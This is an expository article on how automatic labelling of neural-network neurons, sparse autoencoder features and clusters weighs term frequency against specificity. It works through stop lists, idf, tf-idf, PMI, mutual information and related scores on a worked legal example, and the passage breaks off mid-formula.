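# Frequency and specificity weighting in automatic labels for neurons, features and clusters

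## What is being named and how a term is scored

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to learn what those numbers stand for. They usually collect the inputs on which one number is high and look for what those inputs have in common. If most of them concern lawsuits, "lawsuits" is a fair name. In automatic labelling, a program does this work and has to choose one word or phrase from the many that would fit. It can choose the word that occurs most often in the collected inputs, or one that occurs there and hardly anywhere else. Both rules are reasonable, but they can give different answers.

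### Neurons, features and clusters

A neuron is a number that the network computes by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and passing the result through a simple function. Its value on a given input is called its activation, and in a language model it has a new activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number per input. This includes neurons and directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, but not attention heads, the larger components that carry information from one position in a text to another.

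Single neurons are awkward to name. Most of them are "polysemantic": as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, they are active in contexts that can differ widely from one another. On one account, the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and each concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons at once. To find those directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate two-layer network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few active parts. In a lightly simplified form of the notation that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling Monosemanticity*:

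$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$x$ is the model's list of activations at one token, and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Each $d_i$ is the direction of one sparse feature, $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and large total activation, so nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero on any one token. Researchers call the set of features a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained three dictionaries on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active at a token. One feature is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on discussions of brain science.

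A cluster is a group of inputs, not a component of the network. A program forms a cluster of activations by grouping inputs that produce similar activations in a network. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, run documents through a "reader" model, record which of 65,536 features are active anywhere in each document, and group the documents whose lists overlap most. A cluster of model outputs is a group of texts that a model wrote, such as all the answers in which a chatbot asks the user to clarify the question. A cluster fits the definition of a unit if its activation is defined as 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for the rest.

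### Why a program does the naming

The features in a dictionary start out unnamed, and there are too many for people to name by hand. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical size as 16,384 to 262,144 features, and notes that studies with manual inspection often stop at around a hundred. Recent releases contain many dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with up to a million features in a single dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also covers every layer of seven Qwen models from Alibaba. For one mid-sized model, it has about 64,000 features in each of 36 layers, or more than two million in total. Not all features need names. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, 65% were "dead", meaning that they were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens, but nearly 12 million others remained to be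 named.

A language model can write the names cheaply. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of their set-up at $200 per million features.

People want the names so that they can find the parts of a model that matter for some purpose. McDougall and colleagues mention detecting hallucinations and debugging unexpected behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, but they warn against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without lying. A label that is too broad or too narrow makes that mistake easier. Such labels are also hard to catch because, as Kim and colleagues point out, there is no list of correct names for learned features to check them against. Jiang and colleagues started from 61,521 ready-made labels for their dictionary. When they compared the answers of different models, they had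 the 200 most relevant features relabelled to guard against bad labels.

### From probing text to label

Most methods start by running a large body of inputs, the probing dataset, through the network and recording the unit's activation on each. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text in stretches of 256 tokens. The choice of text determines which units can be named. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never activated on this sample. On the Pile, a text collection closer to the dictionary's training data, the share fell to 1%.

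Next, the program collects the inputs on which the unit is active, which requires a cut-off. For a sparse feature, any value above zero will do. A neuron's activation is seldom exactly zero, so researchers usually count only a top percentile of its values. The program then draws a sample of the active inputs as evidence, and its sampling method can bias the label toward narrow or broad names before any term is scored. Paulo and colleagues drew 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature. When they used only the snippets with the highest activations, the labels were often concise and specific and described those snippets well, but failed to cover the rest of what the feature responded to. When they sampled evenly from all levels of activation, some labels were too broad to mean much.

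The program then lists candidate terms, scores each one against the evidence and keeps the best. Some methods do this with an explicit formula. In the pipeline now common for sparse features, a second language model does all of this in one step by reading the snippets and writing a description. The description is typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). To test the description, a model then predicts from it alone where the unit will be active.

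That pipeline assigns no explicit weight to any word, but the labelling model still has to choose between common and distinctive words. Its choice depends partly on the examples it is given. Jiang and colleagues give it 10 random phrases on which the feature is active and 10 on which it is not, so it can tell that a word occurring in both groups is not distinctive. A model given only active snippets has to rely on its general knowledge of the language to judge which words are unusual.

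### Where candidate terms come from

The obvious source of terms is the text of the snippets where the feature is active. This works for a feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", at least if some snippet also contains "mathematics". It works badly for another example from Kim and colleagues, a feature that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". No word is frequent in those snippets, and the right name, "typos", may not occur in any of them.

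A program can also use the tokens that the unit makes the model more likely to write. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, multiply a feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts the model's last internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. They base the label on the highest-scoring tokens. This needs no probing dataset, but it can be biased toward English tokens. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of slang across languages, reports that features whose signal came only from Hebrew or Russian often still pointed to English tokens, and uses the method only as supporting evidence.

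A feature's inputs and its effect on the output can suggest different names. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about cats and pushes the model towards affectionate language, so "cat" describes its input and "cute" describes its output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. In cases like these, the better word may be missing from the list of candidates, and no weighting scheme can fix that.

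The remaining source of terms is an outside word list, which vision papers call the concept set. Images need one because they come with no words to count. Someone then has to decide whether each term applies to each input, using an annotated dataset, paid raters or another model. The advantage is that a general word such as "pet" can be a candidate label even if it appears nowhere in the data.

### The four counts

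Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the record-keeping with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical neuron is active only on pets, so its record is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The record for the term "dog" is 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Comparing the two records position by position gives four counts. The neuron is active and the term applies in two pictures, only the neuron is active in one, only the term applies in none, and neither holds in three.

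Any score that treats activity and presence as yes-or-no matters is arithmetic on these four numbers. Some methods also use the strength of the activation, which the counts throw away. The usual notation comes from a textbook on searching document collections, Manning, Raghavan and Schütze's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2008), with a class of documents in the place of a unit's active inputs. The first subscript is 1 if the term is present, and the second is 1 if the input belongs to the class:

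- $N_{11}$: term present, unit active
- $N_{10}$: term present, unit not active
- $N_{01}$: term absent, unit active
- $N_{00}$: term absent, unit not active

The textbook's example uses a collection of Reuters news stories, with "poultry" as the class and "export" as the term. The counts are $N_{11}$ = 49, $N_{10}$ = 27,652, $N_{01}$ = 141 and $N_{00}$ = 774,106. "Export" therefore occurs in 49 of the 190 poultry stories, about a quarter, and in about 3.5% of all stories. The word is far more common in poultry stories than elsewhere, but almost every story that contains it is about something else.

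### Labels from the cluster alone, labels by comparison

In the same textbook, Manning, Raghavan and Schütze distinguish cluster-internal labelling from differential labelling, and most of the later disagreement depends on this distinction. A cluster-internal label depends only on the cluster itself. A program might list the terms with the highest weight in the cluster's centroid, which is the average of its documents, or use the title of the document nearest the centroid. Differential labelling compares how terms are distributed in one cluster with how they are distributed in the others. In terms of the four counts, a cluster-internal score can use only $N_{11}$ and $N_{01}$, the active inputs with and without the term, while a differential score also needs the counts for inputs outside the cluster.

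They object that the internal approach cannot distinguish a word that is frequent in the cluster from one that is frequent everywhere. "Year" and "Tuesday" may top the list for a cluster of news stories about oil, though neither word has anything to do with oil. Comparison can also produce poor labels, because a rare term can be peculiar to a cluster without representing it. They report that a differential test with a penalty for rare terms often gives the best labels.

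They also tried both approaches on 10,000 Reuters stories, which an algorithm had sorted into ten clusters, and printed the labels for three of the clusters. The centroid lists contained a few more uninformative terms ("000", "court", "cents", "september") than the lists from mutual information, a differential score ("forces", "desk"). Most terms from either method were good descriptions. Titles were less dependable. One showed that many of the stories in its cluster were about the conflict in Chechnya, which the differential terms did not reveal, but another was about a hurricane and was in an oil cluster only because the hurricane affected oil prices. The example includes no measure of accuracy, so readers have to judge the labels by eye, but it suggests that the choice of method matters less on large news clusters than the principle might lead one to expect.

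### Four words for one feature

A small example with invented, round numbers makes the schemes easier to compare. Suppose a probing dataset contains 10,000 snippets of text and a sparse feature is active on 100 of them. Four words from the active snippets are candidates for the feature's name. One is "estoppel", a legal rule that stops people from going back on a position others have relied on.

| Term | Active, with term ($N_{11}$) | Active, without term ($N_{01}$) | Not active, with term ($N_{10}$) | Not active, without term ($N_{00}$) | All snippets with term |
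|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 95 | 5 | 8,905 | 995 | 9,000 |
| court | 60 | 40 | 240 | 9,660 | 300 |
| judge | 40 | 60 | 40 | 9,860 | 80 |
| estoppel | 3 | 97 | 0 | 9,900 | 3 |

The example makes the task look easier than it is, because this feature is active on 1% of snippets. Paulo and colleagues put the share for a real sparse feature below 0.01% of contexts. At that rate, 10,000 snippets would yield at most one active example on average, and a researcher would need a far larger dataset to fill the same table.

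Four words are candidates for the name of a feature that is active on 100 snippets. "The" is in nearly every snippet, whether or not the feature is active. "Court" is in most of the active snippets, but it appears four times as often where the feature is not active. Half of the snippets containing "judge" activate the feature, but the word is missing from 60 of the active snippets. "Estoppel" appears only in active snippets, but in just three of them.

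## The case for naming a unit by what is frequent in it

A researcher who weights terms by frequency wants the label to cover as much as possible of what the unit responds to. The score of a term $t$ for a unit $u$ is the share of the unit's active inputs that contain the term, a quantity also known as recall:

$$\mathrm{freq}(t,u) = \frac{N_{11}}{N_{11}+N_{01}}$$

For the feature that is active on 100 snippets, "the" scores 0.95, "court" 0.60, "judge" 0.40 and "estoppel" 0.03. The top word is useless as a name, and anyone who defends frequency has to explain how to exclude it. The other words seem sensibly ordered, since "court" appears in far more of the active snippets than "estoppel" does.

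### Why prefer frequent terms

Besides coverage, another reason to use frequency is that a word's frequency score depends only on what is inside the unit. Suppose a researcher deletes the 240 snippets that contain "court" but do not activate the feature. "Court" now occurs only where the feature is active, just like "estoppel", so any score that compares the unit with other text rises sharply for "court". Its frequency score stays at 0.60. Defenders see this stability as an advantage because people cannot easily refer to a unit whose name changes whenever someone adds or removes other material.

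This matters for sparse features because a dictionary's contents depend partly on the random seed used in training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) separates stable features from unstable ones, which do not reliably reappear under a new seed. If a label depended on comparison with the rest of the dictionary, retraining with a new seed could change a feature's label even if the feature stayed the same. The argument is weaker against a method that compares each unit with a fixed body of ordinary text, since retraining does not change that text.

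Counts of frequent terms are also more reliable. If "estoppel" occurs in 3% of the snippets the feature responds to, a random sample of 40, the number Paulo and colleagues drew, has about a 30% chance (0.97^40) of missing it. The same sample would have about 24 snippets containing "court", and that count would seldom fall outside 18 to 30. The problem is worse for unstable features, which provide fewer examples because they are active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

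Tests of distinctiveness have the same problem. *An experimental comparison of label selection methods for hierarchical document clusters* (Moura, dos Santos and Rezende, 2018) describes one that uses the chi-square statistic to check whether a term is spread evenly over the parts of a cluster. The statistic is unreliable for small counts, so the test applies only to terms that occur at least five times in each part, which excludes "estoppel", with three occurrences in all.

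### Terms, centroids and titles

The simplest method counts how often each term occurs in a cluster's documents and uses the most frequent terms as the label. Moura and colleagues count every occurrence, so one document can raise a word's rank by repeating it fifty times. Counting the documents that contain the word, as in the formula above, avoids this.

The centroid method ranks terms by their average weight. For a cluster of $n$ documents, in which term $t$ has weight $w_{i,t}$ in document $i$, the centroid's weight for the term is

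$$c_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{i,t}$$

If the weight is 1 when the term is present and 0 when it is absent, $c_t$ is again the frequency score, which is 0.95 for "the" and 0.60 for "court". Many programs instead give lower weight to words that appear in many documents of the collection. A centroid built from these weights appears to use only information from the cluster, but it also contains information about the background.

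The title of the document nearest the centroid is easier to read than ten loose words and can supply context that the words lack, but it comes from a single document. *Scatter/Gather* (Cutting, Karger and colleagues, 1992) proposed browsing large collections by clustering them, and later work on the system used several titles at once. As Hearst and Pedersen (1996) describe it, the user sees topical terms and several typical titles for each cluster, picks the promising clusters, and continues with the documents in them.

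### The Reuters lists, word by word

The Reuters comparison by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze is more favourable to frequency than their verdict on it suggests. Mutual information measures how much a term's presence reveals about membership of the cluster. For the three clusters they printed, the top ten terms by that score and the top ten by centroid weight overlap heavily ("bpd" is barrels per day):

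| Cluster | In both lists | Centroid only | Mutual information only | Title nearest the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (622 stories) | oil, plant, mexico, production, crude, bpd | power, 000, refinery, gas | barrels, dolly, capacity, petroleum | Hurricane Dolly heads for Mexico coast |
| Russian conflict (1,017) | police, security, people, military, peace, killed, told | russian, grozny, court | troops, forces, rebels | Russia's Lebed meets rebel chief in Chechnya |
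| Grain trade (1,259) | 00, 000, tonnes, traders, futures, wheat, prices, tonne | cents, september | delivery, desk | Export Business - Grain/oilseeds complex |

The two methods agree on 21 of the 30 terms in each set. For the grain cluster, mutual information also selected "000", one of the terms that the textbook cites as a weakness of the centroid method.

For the oil cluster, the mutual information label included "dolly", which is misleading in much the same way as the hurricane title. The centroid label omitted "dolly" and included "refinery" and "gas". In the second cluster, only the centroid's frequent terms would have let a reader locate the conflict, because they included "grozny", the capital of Chechnya. Three clusters are too few to rank the methods, but the distinctive words were not reliably better names here.

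No centroid list contains "the" or "of", though both would be near the top of any raw word count of English news. A step before the comparison had removed or down-weighted the most common words.

### Token lists for sparse features

Snippets of web text have no titles, so researchers often describe a sparse feature by a list of tokens. They can rank the tokens by how strongly the feature activates on them or by how often they occur near its strong activations.

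For some features, a short list of tokens accounts for much of the total activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that, for 30% to 78% of the top-ranked features, 30 tokens account for more than half of the feature's total activation, depending on the model, layer and dataset. However, the study ranks tokens by average activation, so the 30 can include rare tokens that a frequency list would miss.

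Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, start with frequency lists and add which tokens occur together. They ran about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, including code, web addresses, e-mail headers and prose in several languages, through GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. For each of 2,048 features from one dictionary, they took up to 200 positions where the feature was strongly active and kept the 30 most frequent tokens in the surrounding windows. These tokens are the nodes of the feature's graph, and an edge joins two tokens that occur in the same window at least three times.

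They then sorted the features into ten clusters by the similarity of their graphs, and repeated the sorting with plain token counts and with the features' directions in the model. To judge the results, they assigned each feature a rough type (symbols, letters, digits or mixed) and calculated purity, the share of features whose type is the most common in their cluster. Purity was 0.854 for token counts, 0.760 for graphs and 0.754 for directions.

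About three-quarters of the features were of the symbol type, so putting every feature in one cluster would also have scored about 0.75, and the graphs barely improved on that. Unlike the directions, the graphs did isolate one cluster in which letters were most common, but plain token counts produced purer clusters of this kind (0.749 against 0.516). The test favours the token counts because each feature's type comes from its own list of frequent tokens. It measures whether similar features are grouped together, not whether any token on a list would make a good name.

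Symbols were the most common type in nine of the ten graph clusters. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues link this to the syntactic information in the layer they studied. The overall frequency of punctuation may be a simpler contributing cause. Punctuation is common near almost any token, especially in text that contains so much code, so it will appear on a raw frequency list whatever the feature responds to.

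### Deleting the common words

The main objection to frequency is that it ranks terms that are common everywhere highest, as with "the" in the example. Researchers who study sparse features routinely correct for this. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports how often features are active on nouns, verbs and other word classes, and divides each figure by how common the class is in the text. Otherwise nouns would score highly just because they are common.

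The usual fix is to delete such words, called "stop words", before counting. According to *Removing Stopwords*, a teaching page on text search, the ten most common words typically make up 20 to 30 percent of the tokens in an English document and do little to distinguish one document from another. Once stop words are removed, "court" ranks first in the example, at 0.60.

Deleting them brings the background back in. *Dropping common terms*, a section of the textbook by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, gives the general recipe for a stop list: sort all terms by how often they occur in the whole collection, take the most frequent, and often filter them by hand for meaning. A frequency score with a stop list is therefore

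$$\mathrm{score}(t,u) = \mathrm{freq}(t,u)\times s(t)$$

where $s(t)$ is 0 for a term on the list and 1 for any other. Since the list comes mainly from collection-wide counts, $s(t)$ is a crude specificity weight, one that falls from 1 to 0 in a single step. A researcher who downloads a ready-made list skips the counting, but only because someone else has already done it on other text.

The position of the step matters a great deal. Among the 10,000 snippets, "the" occurs in 90%, "court" in 3%, "judge" in 0.8% and "estoppel" in 0.03%. The frequency scores never change in the following table, yet each of the four words wins under some cut-off:

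| Delete terms found in more than | Winner |
|---|---|
| no limit | the |
| 10% of snippets | court |
| 1% of snippets | judge |
| 0.5% of snippets | estoppel |

A cut-off also undermines the claim that frequency labels do not depend on other material. If a researcher adds enough case law to the probing dataset, "court" will pass 10% and be excluded, and the feature's name will change to "judge" even if the feature is active on the same snippets as before.

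A fixed list avoids that but fails on specialised text. The English lists examined in *Stop words*, a chapter of an online textbook on text analysis, are all general-purpose, including one from a search system that Cornell University developed in the 1960s. Such a list will remove "the" from any collection, but it will not remove "court" from a collection of court judgments, where that word may be nearly as common and uninformative. The 25-word list that Manning, Raghavan and Schütze give for Reuters news includes "a", "was" and "with" but omits "year" and "Tuesday", which they give as examples of uninformative words.

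Stop lists can also remove a correct name. Some features respond to only one token, and if that token is "the", "the" is the correct name. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) finds that in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 5.7% of single-token features correspond to one of the 1,000 most common tokens, and two-thirds correspond to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000. A stop list would therefore spoil few of these names, but there would be no sign of an error when it did, because the program would print the next-ranked candidate instead.

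### Phrases, titles and what filtering leaves

Using phrases as labels is another way to keep "the" out. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze recommend noun phrases, and consider highly weighted terms or phrases often more representative than a few titles, even when they aren't filtered for distinctiveness. "Court of appeal" is a better name than "court" for a feature that responds to appeals. But a phrase can't occur in more snippets than its rarest word, and usually occurs in far fewer, so the label loses some of the coverage and the large counts that made frequency attractive. Some phrases are also common everywhere, as "last year" is in news. Using titles as labels also avoids the problem of function words, but the hurricane example shows the risk of relying on one document, and most evidence for neurons and sparse features has no titles.

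Filtering is the strongest of the replies. Moura and colleagues tested how well frequency works after filtering when they compared sixteen labelling methods on nested clusters of documents. Before running any method, they removed stop words and kept only terms found in roughly 1% to 10% of the documents. Of the four candidates for the legal feature, only "court" would survive that filter, so the label would be settled before any scoring.

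One study used up to ten label terms for each cluster as a search query and checked whether the query retrieved the cluster's documents and few others. The score, F, is the harmonic mean of the share of the cluster's documents that the query found and the share of its results that belonged to the cluster. On four collections of 321 to 385 articles, the most frequent terms scored between 0.074 and 0.079. Multiplying the same counts by weights that favour rarer terms gave scores between 0.081 and 0.090, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. On 65,991 abstracts of cancer research, with queries that also included the labels of the enclosing clusters, plain frequency scored 0.0013 and the weighted version 0.0022.

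All of these scores are very low. On the small collections, the queries found nearly every document in the target cluster but also many others, so the test is a weak measure of how useful a label would be to a reader. On a different measure, how strongly the label's words are associated in Wikipedia, the most frequent terms did slightly better on the cancer abstracts (0.11 against 0.10). The difference in retrieval still suggests that filtering is not enough, because every term found in more than 10% of the abstracts had already been removed, and a weight that falls gradually as a term becomes more common still improved the result.

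## The case for naming a unit by what is distinctive of it

Specificity weighting gives a word less weight the more common it is in the background collection, whereas a stop list either removes a word or leaves its weight unchanged. The argument for specificity weighting is that people use a label to learn which inputs activate the unit, and a word that would fit almost any input cannot help them.

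The legal feature is active on 1% of the 10,000 snippets. It is active on 1.06% of the snippets that contain "the", so the word barely helps predict whether the feature is active. The feature is active on 20% of the snippets that contain "court", 50% of those that contain "judge" and 100% of those that contain "estoppel". A term's precision is the fraction of inputs containing it that activate the unit.

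Labels also need to distinguish units from one another. In a dictionary with millions of features, hundreds might respond to legal text, and "court" could be the most frequent content word for most of them. Each of those labels would be accurate, but nobody could use them to find the feature that responds to bail hearings. *Automatic Labeling of Multinomial Topic Models* (Mei, Shen and Zhai, 2007) lists discrimination between topics among its requirements for a good label, along with coverage of the whole topic. On this view, a label should depend on the other units, and defenders of frequency object to that dependence.

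### A weight for rarity

Most later schemes build on a weight that comes from library search. Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, studied systems that match the words of a request against the words that index each document. She argued that a term's specificity depends on its use, whereas the usual view based it on meaning, so that "cocoa" is more specific than "beverage". In one collection about information science, the stem "index-" occurred in 199 of 797 documents. Whatever its meaning, a term that common does little to separate the few relevant documents from the rest.

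Her weight for a term that occurs in $n$ of $N$ documents is $f(N) - f(n) + 1$, where $f$ is the base-2 logarithm rounded up to a whole number. Roughly, each halving of the number of documents adds 1 to the weight. With the 10,000 snippets in place of documents, "the" gets 1, "court" 6, "judge" 8 and "estoppel" 13. Inverse document frequency, or idf, is the same idea without the rounding and the added 1:

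$$\mathrm{idf}(t) = \log_2 \frac{N}{n_t}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of snippets that contain the term, $N_{11}+N_{10}$.

Spärck Jones thought frequent terms had some value. When she deleted the very frequent ones from requests, the highest recall the system could reach fell by at least 30% on all three of her test collections. On the information science collection it fell from 75% to 25%. About half the terms in a typical request were very frequent, so deleting them removed much of what the user had asked for. Her graded weights kept those terms but gave them less influence, and retrieval improved significantly on every collection. The gain was as good as any that other methods had achieved on the same material, including carefully built thesauri. This is good evidence that, at least in search, gradually lowering a term's weight as its frequency rises works better than deleting terms above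 a cutoff.

Idf is less suited to labelling than to search. In search, it only has to weight the words the user chose, which tend to be common. In one of the collections, the average request term occurred in 31.6 documents and the average index term in 9. A labelling program has to rank every word in the unit's examples, including surnames and misspellings that occur once. If it used idf alone, it would always pick one of these rare words. It would also give each word the same score for every unit, because the formula contains no information about the unit.

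The theory behind idf doesn't guarantee good names either. Robertson, of Microsoft Research, reviewed attempts to justify the weight and found those based on information theory problematic. He concluded that the traditional probabilistic model of retrieval does justify it, but that model concerns which documents a searcher will find relevant.

### Frequency multiplied by rarity

To make the score depend on the unit, a program can multiply idf by how often the term occurs there. The product is tf-idf, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency":

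$$\mathrm{tfidf}(t,u) = \mathrm{freq}(t,u) \times \mathrm{idf}(t)$$

"Court" has the highest product of frequency and idf, 3.04, followed by "judge" at 2.79. "Estoppel" has by far the largest idf, 11.70, but its frequency of 0.03 brings its product down to 0.35. "The" has a high frequency but a low idf, so its product is only 0.14.

Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, adapted the formula to clusters. BERTopic is a program that groups documents by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and then names each group. It joins all the documents in a cluster into one long document and scores each term by

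$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}(t,c) \times \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{f(t)}\right)$$

- $\mathrm{tf}(t,c)$ is the number of times term $t$ occurs in cluster $c$.
- $f(t)$ is the number of times it occurs in all clusters together.
- $A$ is the average number of words per cluster.

The fraction $A/f(t)$ is large for a term that is rare compared with the size of a typical cluster. The added 1 keeps the logarithm positive, so even a very common word gets a small weight. Unlike ordinary idf, the formula uses the number of times a term occurs rather than the number of documents or clusters that contain it.

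Suppose the 100 active snippets are one of 100 equal clusters, and each snippet has 32 different words. Then $A$ is 3,200. With natural logarithms, "judge" scores 148.5, "court" 147.4, "the" 28.9 and "estoppel" 20.9. The top two scores are so close that slightly longer or shorter snippets could reverse their order.

Researchers now use this weighting on chatbot conversations. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic* (Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) treats each conversation in a large public dataset as one document and obtains about 30 topics, such as programming, ethics and cloud infrastructure.

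There is less evidence that the weighting itself produces better names. Grootendorst measured coherence, which is high when a topic's top words tend to occur together. On a collection of newsgroup posts, BERTopic scored 0.166. An older topic model scored 0.058, and Top2Vec, which picks the words nearest a cluster's centre, scored 0.192 in its better version. But each system also formed its own clusters, so we can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from naming. A list of words can also be coherent without describing its cluster correctly.

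### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares a term's frequency in the unit with its frequency overall:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(t,u) = \log_2 \frac{p(t\mid u)}{p(t)}$$

Here $p(t\mid u)$ is the term's frequency score, and $p(t)$ is the share of all snippets that contain it. *Word Association Norms Mutual Information and Lexicography* proposed a measure of this kind, the "association ratio", for finding which words go together. Earlier researchers had asked a few thousand people to write down the first word that came to mind for each of 200 words, including "doctor".

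For the legal feature, PMI is 0.08 bits for "the", 4.32 for "court", 5.64 for "judge" and 6.64 for "estoppel". By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the formula is the same when the term and the unit change places:

$$\frac{p(t\mid u)}{p(t)} = \frac{p(u\mid t)}{p(u)}$$

The numerator on the right is the term's precision, and the denominator is the same for every candidate. So for any one unit, PMI ranks the candidates by precision, just as the frequency score ranks them by recall. A PMI of 4.32 bits means the feature is $2^{4.32}$, or 20, times as likely to be active on a snippet with "court" as on a random snippet.

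Mei and colleagues extend the score to phrases. Their simpler method adds up the log ratios of the separate words, which works for "clustering algorithm" but fails when the words are unrelated. For example, a computer science topic can contain both "tree" and "apple" without being about apple trees. Their second method measures the PMI between the whole phrase and each word of the topic in a reference collection, then averages these values with more weight on the topic's more probable words. A phrase then scores well if it tends to appear with the topic's main words. This makes coverage count again, since a phrase related to only one minor word gets a low average.

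A term's PMI cannot exceed $\log_2(1/p(u))$, which is 6.64 for this feature, and every term that occurs only in active snippets reaches that maximum. The high score is reasonable for "estoppel", because the chance that three random snippets would all fall among the active 1% is about one in a million. But a typing error that occurs only once in the whole collection, in an active snippet, also scores 6.64. If 5,000 words occur in one snippet each, about 50 of them will be in active snippets by chance and tie with "estoppel". PMI cannot distinguish them from "estoppel" because it depends only on a ratio of shares, not on the number of snippets used to calculate those shares.

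### Scores that use all four counts

Mutual information keeps track of that number. It averages the log ratio over all four cells of the table, weighting each by its share of the snippets:

$$I(t;u) = \sum_{i,j} \frac{N_{ij}}{N} \log_2 \frac{N\,N_{ij}}{N_{i\cdot}\,N_{\cdot j}}$$

$N_{i\cdot}$ is the number of snippets with or without the term, and $N_{\cdot j}$ is the number on which the feature is active or inactive. For the cell where the term is present and the feature is active, the logarithm is the PMI.

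"Estoppel" has a PMI of 6.64, but that cell holds only 3 of the 10,000 snippets, so it contributes 6.64 × 0.0003, or 0.0020. The same cell for "court" contributes 4.32 × 0.006, or 0.0259. Adding the other three cells gives totals of 0.0217 for "court", 0.0199 for "judge", 0.0020 for "estoppel" and 0.0002 for "the". With no information about a snippet, the uncertainty about whether the feature is active on it is 0.081 bits. Knowing whether "court" is present removes 27% of that uncertainty, while knowing whether "estoppel" is present removes 2%, because "estoppel" is almost always absent.

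Koopman and Wang (2017), in *Mutual Information based labelling and comparing clusters*, change the score in two ways before using it to choose names. First, they divide twice the mutual information by the combined uncertainty about the term and the cluster. For the legal feature, this reverses the order, with "judge" now scoring 0.27 and "court" 0.16, because "court" occurs in more snippets and so has more uncertainty to divide by. Second, they make the score negative for terms that occur less often than expected, because otherwise a word that a cluster conspicuously lacks could become its name.

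Koopman and Wang applied the method to about 60,000 terms and 31 clusters of astrophysics articles. The top terms for one cluster of 1,627 articles were "inflation", "slow roll" and "curvature perturbation". An astrophysicist who saw only the labels could sort the clusters under seven broad headings, such as galaxies, stars and planets. They do not regard one expert's reading as a proper evaluation, and they note that some of the terms make sense only to specialists. This is a drawback of distinctive names. "Reissner nordstrom", from a cluster on black holes, identifies its subject only to someone who already knows the field.

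Chi-squared also uses the four counts. It compares each with the count $E_{ij}$ that would be expected if the term and the unit were unrelated:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(N_{ij} - E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

"Judge" scores highest, with 1,956, and "court" scores 1,128. "Estoppel" scores 297, nearly all of it from one cell, where 0.03 active snippets were expected to contain the word and 3 did. Dividing by 0.03 makes the difference look very large.

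Dunning's *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* objects to tests whose assumptions break down on rare events, which make up much of real text. It recommends likelihood-ratio tests, which work with relatively small samples. For a table of four counts, the likelihood-ratio statistic is the mutual information multiplied by a constant, so both rank the candidates in the same order. The statistic is 28 for "estoppel" and 301 for "court". The evidence for "estoppel" is still statistically strong, but it no longer appears comparable to the evidence for "court", which has twenty times as many active snippets.

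### Log-odds with a prior

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) applied many of these scores to the same US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000, to find the words that best separated Democrats from Republicans. The task is close to labelling, with one party's speeches corresponding to the active inputs and the other party's to the rest.

Ranking words in the abortion debate by the difference in their share of each party's speech put "to" among the top Democratic words and "the" among the top Republican ones. "Fightin' Words" argues against fixing this with a stop list, because these words rank high for being frequent, whatever their grammatical role. A stop list would also remove "her", which has obvious political content in this debate. Ratios had the opposite problem and ranked rare words too high. The odds that a Republican would use a form of "baby" were 5.4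 times a Democrat's, but for "April" they were 7.4 times. When infinite ratios were allowed for words that only one party used, "bankruptcy" came out as the most Democratic word. It came up because of an amendment to a bankruptcy bill that concerned clinic protesters, but few readers would call it a central term of the debate.

Their solution begins with the log-odds ratio. For groups A and B it is

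$$\delta_t = \log\frac{y_t^A+\alpha_t}{n^A+\alpha_0-y_t^A-\alpha_t} - \log\frac{y_t^B+\alpha_t}{n^B+\alpha_0-y_t^B-\alpha_t}$$

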